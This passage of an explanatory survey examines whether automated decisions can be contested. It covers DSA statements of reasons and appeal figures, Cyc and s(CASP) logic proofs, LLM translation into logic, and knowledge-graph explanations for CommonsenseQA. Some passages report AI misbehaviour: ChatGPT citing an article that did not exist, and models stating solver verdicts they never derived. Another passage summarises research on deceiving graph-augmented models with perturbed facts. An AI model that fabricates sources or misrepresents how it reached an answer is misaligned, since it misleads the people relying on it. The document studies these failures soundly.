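The sample of 25 statements is very small, and 23 of them came from a single day. Brandes also saw only the public database entries, so the users may have received fuller explanations. For example, none of the entries explained how to challenge the decision, but the database has no field for that information, and the notice sent to the user must include it.

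The form that platforms fill in may cause some of the vagueness. Ranucci and colleagues cite an estimate that over 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms rather than a law. The form has a category for "other" violations of those terms. Its subcategories include nudity and age restrictions, although they largely overlap with more specific categories. Anything a platform's terms prohibit violates those terms, so a platform can truthfully choose the vague label.

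Specific reasons can also be false. Brandes rewrote an invented decision record so that a split vote looked unanimous, and it passed all four of his automatic checks. A second invented record gave true and complete reasons for a decision that misapplied the rule. It also passed, but a person could find the error by applying the stated rule to the stated evidence. Similarly, if an artist in the same position were given the reason "this post calls for violence against Indigenous people", anyone who read it beside the post could see that it was wrong.

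### Figures on automation and appeals

The Transparency Database held more than 4.7 billion statements in November 2026, according to Brandes, but it does not give a reliable total for automated decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed 630 million statements that eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their transparency reports disclose extensive automation. X reported almost no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because it acted on practically all of the posts in its statements on the day users created them. The European Commission discussed such inconsistencies with the platforms on 2 December 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations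 for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

The latest official totals on appeals come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal analysis of the platforms' own reports, has newer figures for the largest services:

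| Type of appeal | Period | Number | Result against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaints (European Commission) | First two years | 165 million appealed | 30% |
| Internal complaints (Maynard) | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million decided | 39.1% |
| Out-of-court disputes (European Commission) | January to June 2025 | Over 1,800 reviewed | 52% of closed cases |
| Out-of-court disputes (Maynard) | July to December 2025 | 7,770 decided | 85.5% |
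| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 decided | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, no content received | April 2025 to March 2026 | 7,378 decided | All, by default |

Maynard suggests that platforms may lose so much more often outside their own systems because only the stronger cases get that far, or because platforms are too lenient with themselves. The last row of the table suggests a third reason. When a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user without seeing it, and it made 72% of its decisions this way. If platforms count these decisions as defeats in their reports, much of the 85.5% may reflect their failure to send the content in time.

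Most of the default decisions concerned suspended accounts. The Centre asks platforms for the last post that led to the suspension, and they sometimes reply that they cannot find it. This is a basic failure of the audit trail, because a reviewer cannot assess a judgment about a post's language without seeing the post. A default decision does not necessarily restore the account, and the Centre still lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions. An external study for the Commission, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, includes the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions among its five problem areas.

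### What a reversal rate leaves out

A reversal rate covers only the people who appealed, and reasons can change who appeals, so 50 million reversals don't show that statements of reasons work. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and on appeal restores only the wrongly removed ones. With vague notices, 50 people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and so do 50 others, so the platform reverses half of the appeals. With specific reasons, 80 people whose posts were wrongly removed spot the mistake and appeal, but so do 120 others who find something to dispute in the reasons. The reversal rate drops to 40%, although 30 more people get their posts back. The rate can also rise without any more posts being restored, if clear reasons persuade people with weak cases not to appeal.

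A reversal may also be unrelated to the reasons the user received. Meta restored the wampum belt post after the Board selected the case, and nobody had recorded a reason that the artist could refute. The default decisions at Appeals Centre Europe count as wins for users even though no one there reviewed the content.

The quality of the original decisions also affects how often appeals succeed. Maynard found that the shopping platform SHEIN reversed its decision in 93.5% of the complaints it ruled on, and YouTube in 9.6%. It seems more likely that SHEIN makes many bad removals and corrects them readily than that it explains its decisions exceptionally well. YouTube's low figure could mean that its removals are usually right or that its reviewers rarely change their minds.

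A near-perfect reversal rate can conceal a continuing mistake. In the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) decision, Meta had wrongly added a cartoon to a bank of images that its systems use to find and remove copies automatically. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 98% of those appeals. Each successful appeal corrected only one removal, and Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

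To find out whether reasons help, a platform could give specific reasons to randomly chosen users and its usual notice to others. It would then need to compare what share of all wrongly removed posts each group got back, including posts that were never appealed. An independent reviewer would need to judge which removals were wrong, since the platform's own reversals would leave out mistakes it didn't admit.

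### Experiments with appeals

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on how people experience contesting an algorithmic moderation decision. The experiment compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. Participants rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy they found the decision and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved these ratings over having no appeal.

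The result does not show that appeals are useless, because people can resent a process that restores their post or feel well treated by one that politely refuses. The experiment also varied the form of the appeal, not the quality of the reasons. The participants' written appeals are perhaps more informative. Participants disputed the decision itself, but they also objected to the aim of moderating content, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency. Correcting one mistaken premise does not answer these broader objections, just as correcting the landing time would not satisfy the employee who thinks the absence rule is unfair.

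A later study, *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), reports on design workshops with people from communities that had had trouble with moderation. Participants made proposals about who is represented in the system, how the platform communicates and whether it treats people with compassion. The paper opens with Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended under a policy requiring users to go by their real names. He needed somebody at Facebook to accept that Brown Eyes was his real name. A statement of reasons would have told him little, because he already had a good idea of what had gone wrong.

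## Cyc: answers with a recorded logical proof

Cyc is a commonsense system that the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984. It works out its answers from written statements in logical steps and records the steps. Cycorp, the company Lenat later led, still offers Cyc to businesses.

### Writing down common sense

Cyc's knowledge base consists of facts and rules of thumb that people wrote by hand. Lenat (1995) gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Books seldom include such statements, because readers already know them.

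Cycorp's staff found many of Cyc's commonsense rules by looking for places where ordinary text relies on the reader's knowledge. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". "Its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", it refers to the barn. A staff member notes that horses have heads and barns have roofs, generalizes each fact as far as it still normally holds ("animals have heads"), and translates the result into CycL, Cyc's formal language.

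Most of Cyc's assertions are defaults. Cyc sorts them into contexts, so it can list several Jedi in the context of *Star Wars* and record that none exist in the real world. According to Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), the justification for every assertion ends in a record of who entered it as true, when, and in what context.

Cycorp says Cyc's knowledge base contains more than 25 million explicit statements about 1.5 million concepts. It gave the same figures in 2021, so either the knowledge base has grown little since then or Cycorp has not updated the figures.

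### From statements to an answer

Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc reasons with a question about a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? Six rules of thumb connect the scene to the answer:

- People love their children.
- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
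- Learning that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes a person happy.
- Happy people smile.

The program starts by assuming that the person is not smiling, then combines statements two at a time. The first two rules together imply that people love their daughters, so this person loves this daughter. After about half a dozen more steps, the program reaches a contradiction. It takes the scene and the six rules as true, so the assumption must be false and the person is smiling. The chain of steps answers the question "why?", and Cyc uses templates to turn it into readable, if stilted, English.

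The logic is sound, but a parent watching through tears might not smile. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result a strong argument and put "theorem proving" in quotation marks. They warn that errors become more likely as chains get longer, and Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step used a default that held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would hold in only 37% of cases. The conclusion could still be true for other reasons, but a complete record of a long argument gives only weak assurance that its conclusion is right.

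### Expressive logic is slow

A knowledge graph can store "Casey works as an engineer" but has trouble with "Casey believes that Lara performed the patient examination", because that statement contains another. CycL can express both. It can also distinguish "every Swede has a king" from "every Swede has a mother". The two sentences have the same form, but Swedes all have the same king and not all the same mother.

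Searching for proofs in such a rich language takes a very long time. Lenat admits in a footnote that more than a million queries in a row timed out after reaching Cyc's general theorem prover, its method of last resort. Around 2013 Cycorp quietly switched the prover off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran faster.

Cyc now relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each with its own copy of the knowledge it needs in a convenient format. To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover would follow dozens of "is located in" links. A specialised module has worked out all such chains in advance and looks up the answer in one step. Cyc also limits the time it spends on a question, so it may fail to find an argument against a decision even when one exists.

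### What Lenat and Marcus ask of a trustworthy system

In their paper, Lenat and Marcus argue that large language models are trained to be plausible but not necessarily correct. They describe a doctor who asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer. ChatGPT cited an article that did not exist, although the journal was real and the named authors had published in it. The paper lists sixteen capabilities that an AI should have before people trust it where errors have serious consequences. Three of them matter most to anyone who wants to challenge a decision.

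One of Lenat and Marcus's requirements is that a system should explain its answers. A person should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" and get more and more basic reasons, until the system reaches first principles or facts that someone gave it. It should also know the source of everything it used. Lenat and Marcus concede that people rarely hold each other to this standard, but they think important decisions about health or money call for it.

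They also ask for defeasibility, the ability to revise earlier beliefs and answers when new information arrives. In critical applications, the system might have to tell people that it is retracting an answer it gave them. This would help the employee with the Monday flight if the personnel office had already received the word "unexcused".

A trustworthy system should also collect arguments for and against each possible answer. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, but in the example most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque. Cyc keeps both arguments and prefers the one for Basque because it is more specific. According to Cycorp, when strong arguments conflict and neither is preferable, Cyc accepts neither the statement nor its negation.

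Lenat and Marcus propose combining Cyc with language models rather than replacing language models with it. As an example of Cyc explaining the output of a statistical method, they describe a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Researchers had databases of patients' genomes and diseases, from which they could calculate correlations between single mutations and illnesses, but many of these were noise. Cyc treated each correlation as a hypothesis and looked for a causal chain that could explain it. In one chain, the mutation lay next to a gene that produced a protein, which could speed up a certain reaction. Ten steps later, the effects interfered with how the body breaks down bone, and the patient developed osteoporosis early.

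Such a chain is an explanation after the fact, because Cyc was given the disease it had to arrive at. But the chain also included predictions that researchers could check in the patient database, for example that the patient would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D. A false chain could therefore fail a test, however convincing it sounded. Lenat and Marcus do not report how many chains passed.

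### The absence decision as a short program

The decision about the employee's absence is small enough to write as a logic program, shown below in the notation of s(CASP), an open-source reasoner. The sign ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and "not" means there is no evidence for what follows.

```
unexcused :- could_start_at_9, absent_at_9.
could_start_at_9 :- landed_in_morning, not lives_far_away, not unfit.
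landed_in_morning :- landed_at_6, not landed_in_evening.
unfit :- sick.
landed_at_6.
absent_at_9.
```

The first line is the employer's rule. The next two contain the defaults, and the fourth is the statement that a sick person is unfit for work. The last two are facts from the employee's message and the attendance record.

s(CASP) works backwards from a goal, in this case "unexcused". To prove it, the program has to prove that she could have started at 9 and that she was absent at 9. The first of these sends it to the second line, which sends it to the third, and so on until it reaches facts or conditions for which there is no contrary evidence. The steps that succeeded form the justification, which in English would read roughly as follows:

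- The absence is unexcused, because
  - she could have started at 9, because
    - she landed in the morning, since she landed at 6 and there is no evidence that she landed in the evening,
    - there is no evidence that she lives far away, and
    - there is no evidence that she was unfit;
  - and she was absent at 9.

Now suppose she reports that she was sick on the plane, and a clerk adds the line "sick." to the program. s(CASP) can then prove that she was unfit, so the condition "not unfit" fails. It can no longer prove that she could have started at 9, and no other rule leads to "unexcused", so the clerk has withdrawn that conclusion without deleting anything. Adding "landed_in_evening." after seeing her boarding pass would have the same effect.

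When a goal fails, a user can query its negation to learn why, as Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*. Here the query "not unexcused" would succeed, and its justification would include the illness.

The lines that begin "there is no evidence" are the most useful to the employee because they show her what information the program lacks. But they cover only exceptions that somebody thought of. If border officers had held her until noon, a clerk could add "held_at_border." and the result would stay the same, since no rule uses that fact. Programmers can prepare for this by giving every default a catch-all condition. In a bird example from Tudor and colleagues, a bird flies if it is not abnormal, and a separate line marks penguins as abnormal. With a similar condition in the absence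 program, the clerk could add a line that makes a person held at the border an exception. A human would then make the judgment, and the new line would record it.

### The claims for s(CASP)

Tudor and colleagues present s(CASP) as a middle ground between language models, which they say nobody can audit, and Cyc, which they consider too complex and closed. They argue that a few general mechanisms can do the work of Cyc's 1,100 reasoners. They add two requirements to Lenat and Marcus's sixteen, detecting inconsistencies and reasoning about several possible worlds, and grade three kinds of system:

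| System | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| s(CASP) | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Cyc | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Deep learning, including language models | 4 | 5 | 9 |

These grades are opinions, and one of the five graders, Joaquín Arias, developed s(CASP). The graders had no access to Cyc and say this made parts of it hard to judge. They fail Cyc on "quantifier-fluency" because they take the term to mean reasoning with missing information, but CycL has the quantifiers that Lenat and Marcus meant by it. Several of s(CASP)'s good grades come from separate applications, including chatbots in which a language model generates the dialogue.

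The table is therefore poor evidence that s(CASP) is better than Cyc. The claim about explanation is easier to accept, because the justification that s(CASP) prints is the derivation itself. The employer would still have to record who wrote each rule and when, information that Cyc stores with each assertion.

### The cost of the knowledge

s(CASP) does not come with Cyc's millions of statements, so somebody has to supply the rules. Lenat and Marcus estimate that the Cyc knowledge base took four decades and 2,000 person-years. Hiring more people did not help, because larger teams generally got less done in total. Liu, in *Cyc*, an essay that calls itself an obituary for the project, puts the bill at 200 million dollars.

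Cycorp says it has already done most of this work. It reports that Cyc typically contains over 99% of the knowledge a new application needs, and that one network-security system enlarged the knowledge base by only one ten-thousandth. For a base of 25 million statements, that would be about 2,500 new ones. An employer with a few pages of absence rules might need fewer, but they would include local facts that no general knowledge base contains, such as how long the journey from the airport takes. Lenat and Marcus themselves say that Cyc's knowledge is often not deep or broad enough.

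Programs can also learn rules from data. Tudor and colleagues describe a family of algorithms that learn default rules with exceptions, in a form s(CASP) can run. If such an algorithm learned the bad rule about Monday absences from an employer's old records, the rule would at least appear in the justification, where the employee could object to it.

Outsiders have had little chance to test how well Cyc works. Cycorp reports hundreds of deployments, but it keeps the knowledge base and inference engine private, and around 2017 it withdrew OpenCyc, a free version with a small part of the content. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence and says the company's secrecy has made matters worse. An absence program doesn't need general intelligence, but there is no good public measurement of Cyc's accuracy on narrower tasks either. *A community-driven vision for a new knowledge resource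 for AI* (2025), a report on a workshop of more than 50 researchers, includes among its promising ideas an open framework in which many contributors share modules of knowledge under common conventions.

### Translation happens before the proof

The employee wrote "my flight home landed at 6 on Monday", and a person or machine translated this into the symbol "landed_at_6" in the program above. The proof doesn't show whether the translation was accurate. A careless translator might have written "landed_at_6_am". The justification would then omit the default about the morning and instead include a fact with the employee's message as its source. Every later step would be valid, but the record would attribute to her a statement she never made.

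Smaller translation errors can also spoil a proof. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) mentions translations that invent a premise, or that use "like" in one place and "likes" in another, which a solver treats as unrelated. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists other errors, such as a missing "not" or swapped arguments, which would turn "Ann manages Bob" into "Bob manages Ann". Part of its list comes from an analysis of 604,000 faulty translations by students, so replacing the software with a person would not remove the problem.

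Supporters of logic-based systems reply that language models can now translate between sentences and logic. Lenat and Marcus had GPT-3 translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked impressive at first, but they then noticed that it treated the date as the thing touching the object. They still thought it might be close enough for Cyc to repair. Tudor and colleagues say that language models do this translation with high accuracy, and they cite a restaurant chatbot in which s(CASP) does the reasoning.

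Recent models can write well-formed logic. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) reports a method whose output is syntactically correct up to 99% of the time. But a well-formed formula can still mean the wrong thing. *LOGICPO* (2025) notes that logic engines can catch errors of form, while errors of meaning are harder to detect, especially when the final answer happens to be right. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Of 145 translations that had failed an evaluation, made by seven systems, 132 contained real translation errors, and some of these reduced the statement to just "true".

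The evidence closest to the absence case comes from *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026). Five language models translated clauses from real non-disclosure agreements into logic, and a solver then determined whether a given statement followed from the clause, contradicted it or did neither. A statement *H* follows from a clause *P* if *P* and not-*H* cannot both be true. With translations by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the procedure gave the wrong result, or none, in 25.5% of cases. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the figure was 54.7%, worse than always choosing the most common label. Stronger models have come out since, so today's rates may be lower.

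Not all of these failures would produce a false proof. With Claude's translations, the solver wrongly found that a neutral statement followed from the clause in 3.9% of cases, and it missed one that did follow in 5.4%. Wrong verdicts of every kind add up to 12% of cases, so the generated code presumably gave no verdict in the remaining failures, which make up 13.5%. In ordinary logic, a missing premise can only block a conclusion, so omitting one is fairly safe. With default rules, a missing premise can also allow a false conclusion. If the translator leaves out the employee's remark that she was sick, for example, the program can prove "unexcused".

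Some of the difficulty comes from the language itself. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, they changed 71 from "follows" to "neutral" because the inference needed an assumption that the contract did not state. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement followed or needed a further assumption. A translator for a commonsense system has to make the same judgment when deciding whether to write down an assumption.

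Wang and colleagues also asked the models to give the solver's verdict themselves. Claude got 83.0% right this way, compared with 74.5% when the real solver worked from Claude's translations. But the models often reported verdicts that contradicted the solver, without having carried out the formal reasoning. An employer who chose the more accurate version would have a formal argument on file, but that argument would not have produced the decision.

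It is safer to translate the employer's rules once, test them and store them. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) describe such a product from their company, Aethis. Language models draft the rules with references to the source text, experts supply test cases, and a solver applies the approved version. The product gave the correct answer in all 225 test scenarios, but the correct answers came from the same rules, so agreement was almost guaranteed. Simpson and colleagues say the engine guarantees that the rules are executed correctly, but not that they were specified correctly.

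Stored rules have the advantage of staying the same. Simpson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's score on a set of insurance questions rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, even though the model's name and the prompt had not changed. A reviewer who reruns an old case on such a model may therefore not be testing the system that decided it.

Their test cases supplied each applicant's details in labelled fields, so the engine never had to interpret a message like the employee's. When the input is free text, an employer could translate the formal version back into English and show it to the person before deciding. Cyc's fixed templates suit this better than a language model, which might hide the mistake. "You landed at 6 in the morning" is stilted, but the employee would know at once whether it was true.

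## Knowledge-graph paths as evidence for CommonsenseQA answers

Writing Cyc's knowledge by hand took decades, so some researchers looked for readable evidence that took less work to produce. They trained neural networks to answer questions using everyday facts from ConceptNet, the knowledge graph used to create the CommonsenseQA questions. The evidence for an answer was then a path of links from a concept in the question to a concept in the answer.

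According to *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025), ConceptNet connects more than 8 million concepts through 34 kinds of relation.

### How KagNet chooses an answer

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *KagNet*, described a system that scores each possible answer separately and picks the one with the highest score. Given the question "What would you put in a teakettle?" and the option "water", a system of this kind works as follows:

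1. It looks up the words of the question and the option in ConceptNet, ignoring very common words. Here it would find "put", "teakettle" and "water".
2. It collects the paths of up to three links between each question concept and each answer concept.
3. It drops doubtful paths. A separate model estimates how believable each link is, and the program multiplies the estimates along the path. About two-thirds of the paths survived this step.
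4. It turns each remaining path into a vector, which is a list of numbers. One network adjusts each concept's vector to fit its neighbours in the graph, which helps with ambiguous words such as "close". Another reads the links of the path in order.
5. It gives each path an attention weight, a number that sets how much the path counts, and then weights the pairs of concepts in the same way.
6. It adds everything up and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1.

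Meanwhile a language model, BERT in the main version, reads the question and the option as ordinary text and produces a vector for them. This text vector enters the sum in step 6, which has the form

*g* = Σ *β* [*R* ; *T*]

The sum runs over all pairs of a question concept and an answer concept. *β* is the attention weight of the pair, and *R* combines the paths between the two concepts. *T* is computed from the two concepts and the text vector, and the semicolon denotes concatenation. *T* does not use the paths, so the network can learn to score an answer from the text even when the paths are useless.

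To explain an answer, a user picks the concept pairs with the highest attention weights and reads the top one or two paths for each. Lin and colleagues say that these weights make the system transparent and its inferences trustworthy. They support this with a worked example in which sensible paths received higher weights than noisy ones. They do not test whether the answer depended on those paths.

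They do report that the matching step ignores words such as "not", so KagNet can choose the opposite of the right answer. If the absence program worked this way, it might look up the concept "well" when the employee wrote "I was not well".

### What a path looks like

Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *SALKG*, print three paths for the teakettle question, sampled at random from the facts that a later model of the same family received for "water":

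- A teakettle is a kind of *x*, and water is located at *x*.
- "Put" is related to *x*, and *x* is used for water.
- A teakettle is a kind of *x*, and *x* is used for water.

The *x* stands for the middle concept in each path. The model leaves it out of its calculation, perhaps to keep the path general, as Chan and colleagues suggest. But a reader needs to know which concepts a link connects to check whether it is true. A reader will probably guess "kettle" in the first and third paths, but almost anything could be related to "put".

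Even with "kettle" filled in, the paths do not include the fact that people put water in teakettles. The reader has to infer it from "water is located at a kettle". Someone who already knows the answer can do this easily, which may make the path look like a better explanation than it is.

Like Cyc, ConceptNet contains only general knowledge, so the facts about the employee's Monday would still have to come from her message and the attendance record.

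### What replaced these systems

KagNet answered 58.9% of the official CommonsenseQA test questions correctly, compared with 56.7% for BERT alone. With RoBERTa, a stronger language model, adding KagNet raised accuracy on the 1,221 development questions only from 77.47% to 77.56%, a gain of about one question.

Several successors combined text and graph in other ways. *VisKG-LM* (Peng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists their scores on a common split of the data. RoBERTa alone got 68.7%, and adding a graph component raised this to 71.1% with MHGRN, 73.4% with QA-GNN and 74.0% with GreaseLM. In the tests by Duan and colleagues, recent language models got between 84.5% and 91.0% without a graph. Those figures come from a different and smaller sample, but the gap is wide enough to make the KagNet family obsolete as a way of getting right answers.

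Newer systems give the graph to a large language model. KnowGPT puts facts from ConceptNet into the model's prompt. In *ARK-V1* (Klein and Ohnemus, 2025), the model explores a graph step by step to answer questions that need both common sense and facts about little-known people or things. The older systems still matter here because researchers have tested their paths more thoroughly, and the newer ones have some of the same problems.

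### Changing the facts in the graph

If a model bases its answers on facts, false facts should make it less accurate. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, using MHGRN and a Relation Network, a simpler relative of KagNet that also weights paths by attention. They trained both models on the original ConceptNet, froze them, altered the links throughout the graph and tested the models again. They used questions from CommonsenseQA and from OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions with four options each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

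| Graph during the test | Relation Network, CommonsenseQA | MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | Relation Network, OpenBookQA | MHGRN, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text-only model) | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Original | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped between links | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Each relation replaced by the least likely one | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Links redirected to other concepts | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
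| All but ten links deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Relations replaced by a trained search | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |

On OpenBookQA, the Relation Network scored 66.8% both with the whole of ConceptNet and with only ten links left. The graph component still added almost five points over the text-only model, but the benefit must have come from something other than the paths.

The CommonsenseQA results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. All four simple alterations eliminated the gain from the graph, which is what should happen if the models used its content. Only the trained search preserved some of the gain, slightly more than half. It replaced relations with ones that made little sense and was rewarded for keeping the model's answers close to the correct ones. This shows that a largely nonsensical graph can help a model choose right answers, although Raman and colleagues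 had to search for one.

In one example, James decides against printing his cards because he wants them to be more personal. The correct answer is "handwritten". In the original graph, the top path is "print is the antonym of handwritten", and after the search it is "print does not desire handwritten". If a model chooses "handwritten" with either link, proving that link false would not change its answer.

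Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the top path for each answer option, using 30 questions per graph from each test. On a scale from 0 to 1, CommonsenseQA paths from the original graph scored 0.36 for making sense and 0.08 for relevance to the question and answer, while those from the altered graph scored 0.35 and 0.12. The raters therefore saw little difference between real facts and scrambled ones. They agreed with each other only slightly, and some of the low relevance is expected because most of the paths belonged to wrong options. But an affected person would find such paths hard to use even if they were faithful.

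Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. In a comparison by Chan and colleagues, BERT alone scored 55.4% and BERT with a graph scored 56.7%. The model with the graph correctly answered 10.6% of the questions that BERT alone missed, but it missed another 9.4% that BERT alone got right, with both figures being shares of all questions. Two separately trained networks would differ somewhat anyway. Still, a fact can decide one person's answer without changing average accuracy, so a reviewer who wants to know whether a path mattered in a particular case has to change that path and rerun the case.

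### Giving each question the wrong graph

In *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, Aglionby and Teufel (2022) argue that the part of these models that reads the text can work out an answer by itself and pass it to the final step, as *T* does in KagNet. An explanation taken only from the graph therefore leaves out some of what produced the answer, however carefully it is extracted.

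To measure how much it leaves out, they shuffled the graphs so that each question came with facts retrieved for another. The teakettle question, for example, might get the facts about James's cards. If the answer depends on the graph, accuracy should fall to 20%, the level of guessing among five options. The closer it falls to 20%, the more faithful the graph explanations can be.

They tested MHGRN and QA-GNN with RoBERTa, retraining ten times for each condition. They then made two changes to the design. They removed the text vector from the final step, so that the answer had to come out of the graph component, and then they also stopped training the part that reads the text. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, in per cent:

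| Design | QA-GNN, right graph | QA-GNN, wrong graph | MHGRN, right graph | MHGRN, wrong graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.3 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 69.1 |
| Text vector removed from the final step | 64.7 | 60.7 | 24.7 | 19.6 |
| Text reader also left untrained | 30.5 | 19.5 | 24.5 | 19.8 |

In their original form, both models did about as well with another question's facts as with facts for the question they were answering. The differences of roughly half a point were not statistically significant.

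Removing the text vector from the final step was enough to keep the text reader's answer from reaching MHGRN's output, because MHGRN otherwise uses the text only to weight each path. QA-GNN adds the text vector to the graph as an extra node, so the text reader's answer could still reach the output through that node. Leaving the text reader untrained prevented this too, and accuracy with the wrong graph dropped to chance.

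The main technical reply to the criticism of graph explanations is that a system can be built so that its answer has to go through the selected facts. But with this design, QA-GNN's accuracy with the right graph fell from 70.3% to 30.5%, which is too low for an employer to use it to decide absences. Aglionby and Teufel think the loss may be partly due to poor graphs, since the same design got 40.7% on OpenBookQA. They also point out that a faithful explanation is useful to developers even when it is implausible, because it shows them what to fix.

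The shuffling test appears to conflict with the CommonsenseQA results of Raman and colleagues, where altering the facts removed the benefit of the graph. The results probably differ because Raman and colleagues froze their models after training, so a model that had learned to rely on the graph could not adjust to the altered facts. A model trained with shuffled graphs can learn to ignore them. Shuffling therefore shows that a model of this design can do without the graph, while altering the facts after training shows whether a particular model relied on it. The second test matters more for a disputed decision, because an employer would not retrain the program between the decision and the complaint.

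Aglionby and Teufel say their measure is a proxy that may overstate or understate how faithful explanations are. They also doubt that attention weights pick out the facts that mattered, even within the graph component. A later paper, *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning* (2023), discusses methods designed to do this better and finds that measuring their faithfulness is still difficult.

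### Comparing the model's facts with people's

A system could faithfully report the facts it used, even if nobody would think of those facts. Aglionby studied this problem in his Cambridge thesis, *Selective contrastive explanations using knowledge graphs for commonsense question answering*. To get a cleaner graph for this work, he translated facts from WorldTree, a dataset of science explanations, into a new format. The resulting graph has 14,000 links and contains explanations for 1,778 school science questions.

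Aglionby's graph is much smaller than ConceptNet, but it has 2.7 times fewer redundant concepts than a popular commonsense graph. Redundancy makes a graph harder to correct, because if the same idea has two entries, fixing a false link at one may leave an equivalent link at the other. Aglionby also found that choosing a model's facts by whether similar facts appeared in comparable explanations raised accuracy by up to 39% over the standard way of selecting them.

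He then asked people which facts an explanation needed, and found the weak agreement of 0.34 mentioned earlier. Rycolab's *Collecting Knowledge Graph Explanations for Commonsense QA via Counterfactual Annotation*, the abstract of a talk by Aglionby, says such figures are low partly because people disagree about how much detail to include. He proposed asking them to explain a counterfactual situation as well and looking at what changed between the two explanations. Someone explaining why water goes in a teakettle might mention that a teakettle is an object, but that would still be true if the answer were different, so the comparison would exclude it.

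Finally, Aglionby compared these human explanations with faithful ones from two models, using graph edit distance, which counts the additions, removals and replacements needed to turn one graph into another. The normalised distance is 0 for identical graphs and rises as they share less. The average was 0.81, so most of each model's explanation would have to change to match the human one. Because the models' explanations were faithful, the distance reflects a difference in the facts used and not just poor reporting.

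Some of that distance may come from disagreement among the annotators. With agreement at 0.34, two annotators' explanations of the same question could also be quite far apart, and the distance between them would be a fairer baseline than zero. The thesis still gives a reason to expect problems in practice. An employee who receives a faithful explanation from such a model may consider most of its facts irrelevant, and she would not know which to dispute.

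### Learning when the graph is useful

Models in this family also use the graph for every question, even when it contains nothing relevant. SalKG, by Chan and colleagues, trains them to identify when the graph helps.

The method needs two trained models, one with the graph and one without. For a correct option, the graph's usefulness is the probability the model with the graph gives that option minus the probability the other model gives it. For a wrong option the subtraction is reversed, since a useful graph should make wrong answers less likely. If the result exceeds a threshold of 0.01, the graph counts as useful for that option. Another network learns to predict this label for new questions, where the correct answer isn't marked, and the system mixes the two models' answers according to the prediction.

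SalKG can also score a single path by removing it and measuring how far the probability of the answer falls. The full version trains the attention weights to favour paths that scored well. The largest improvement on CommonsenseQA was 2.76 points, from 71.4% to 74.1%, for a Relation Network with RoBERTa. Chan and colleagues tried six combinations of models on this dataset, and only this one had a statistically significant gain at the 5% level.

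Shuffling the graph's relation labels lowered the accuracy of MHGRN with RoBERTa from 73.1% to 67.4%, below the 69.7% of the text-only model, so wrong relations clearly harmed it. The version of SalKG that only decides when to use the graph fell from 73.6% to 72.5%. It lost less accuracy because it can ignore the graph. This ability makes it more accurate, but also means that correcting a fact in the graph will change its answer less often.

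SalKG produces one number that an affected person might want, the share of the final answer that came from the model with the graph. If that share is close to zero, she can ignore the paths. A high share is harder to interpret, because that model also reads the text.

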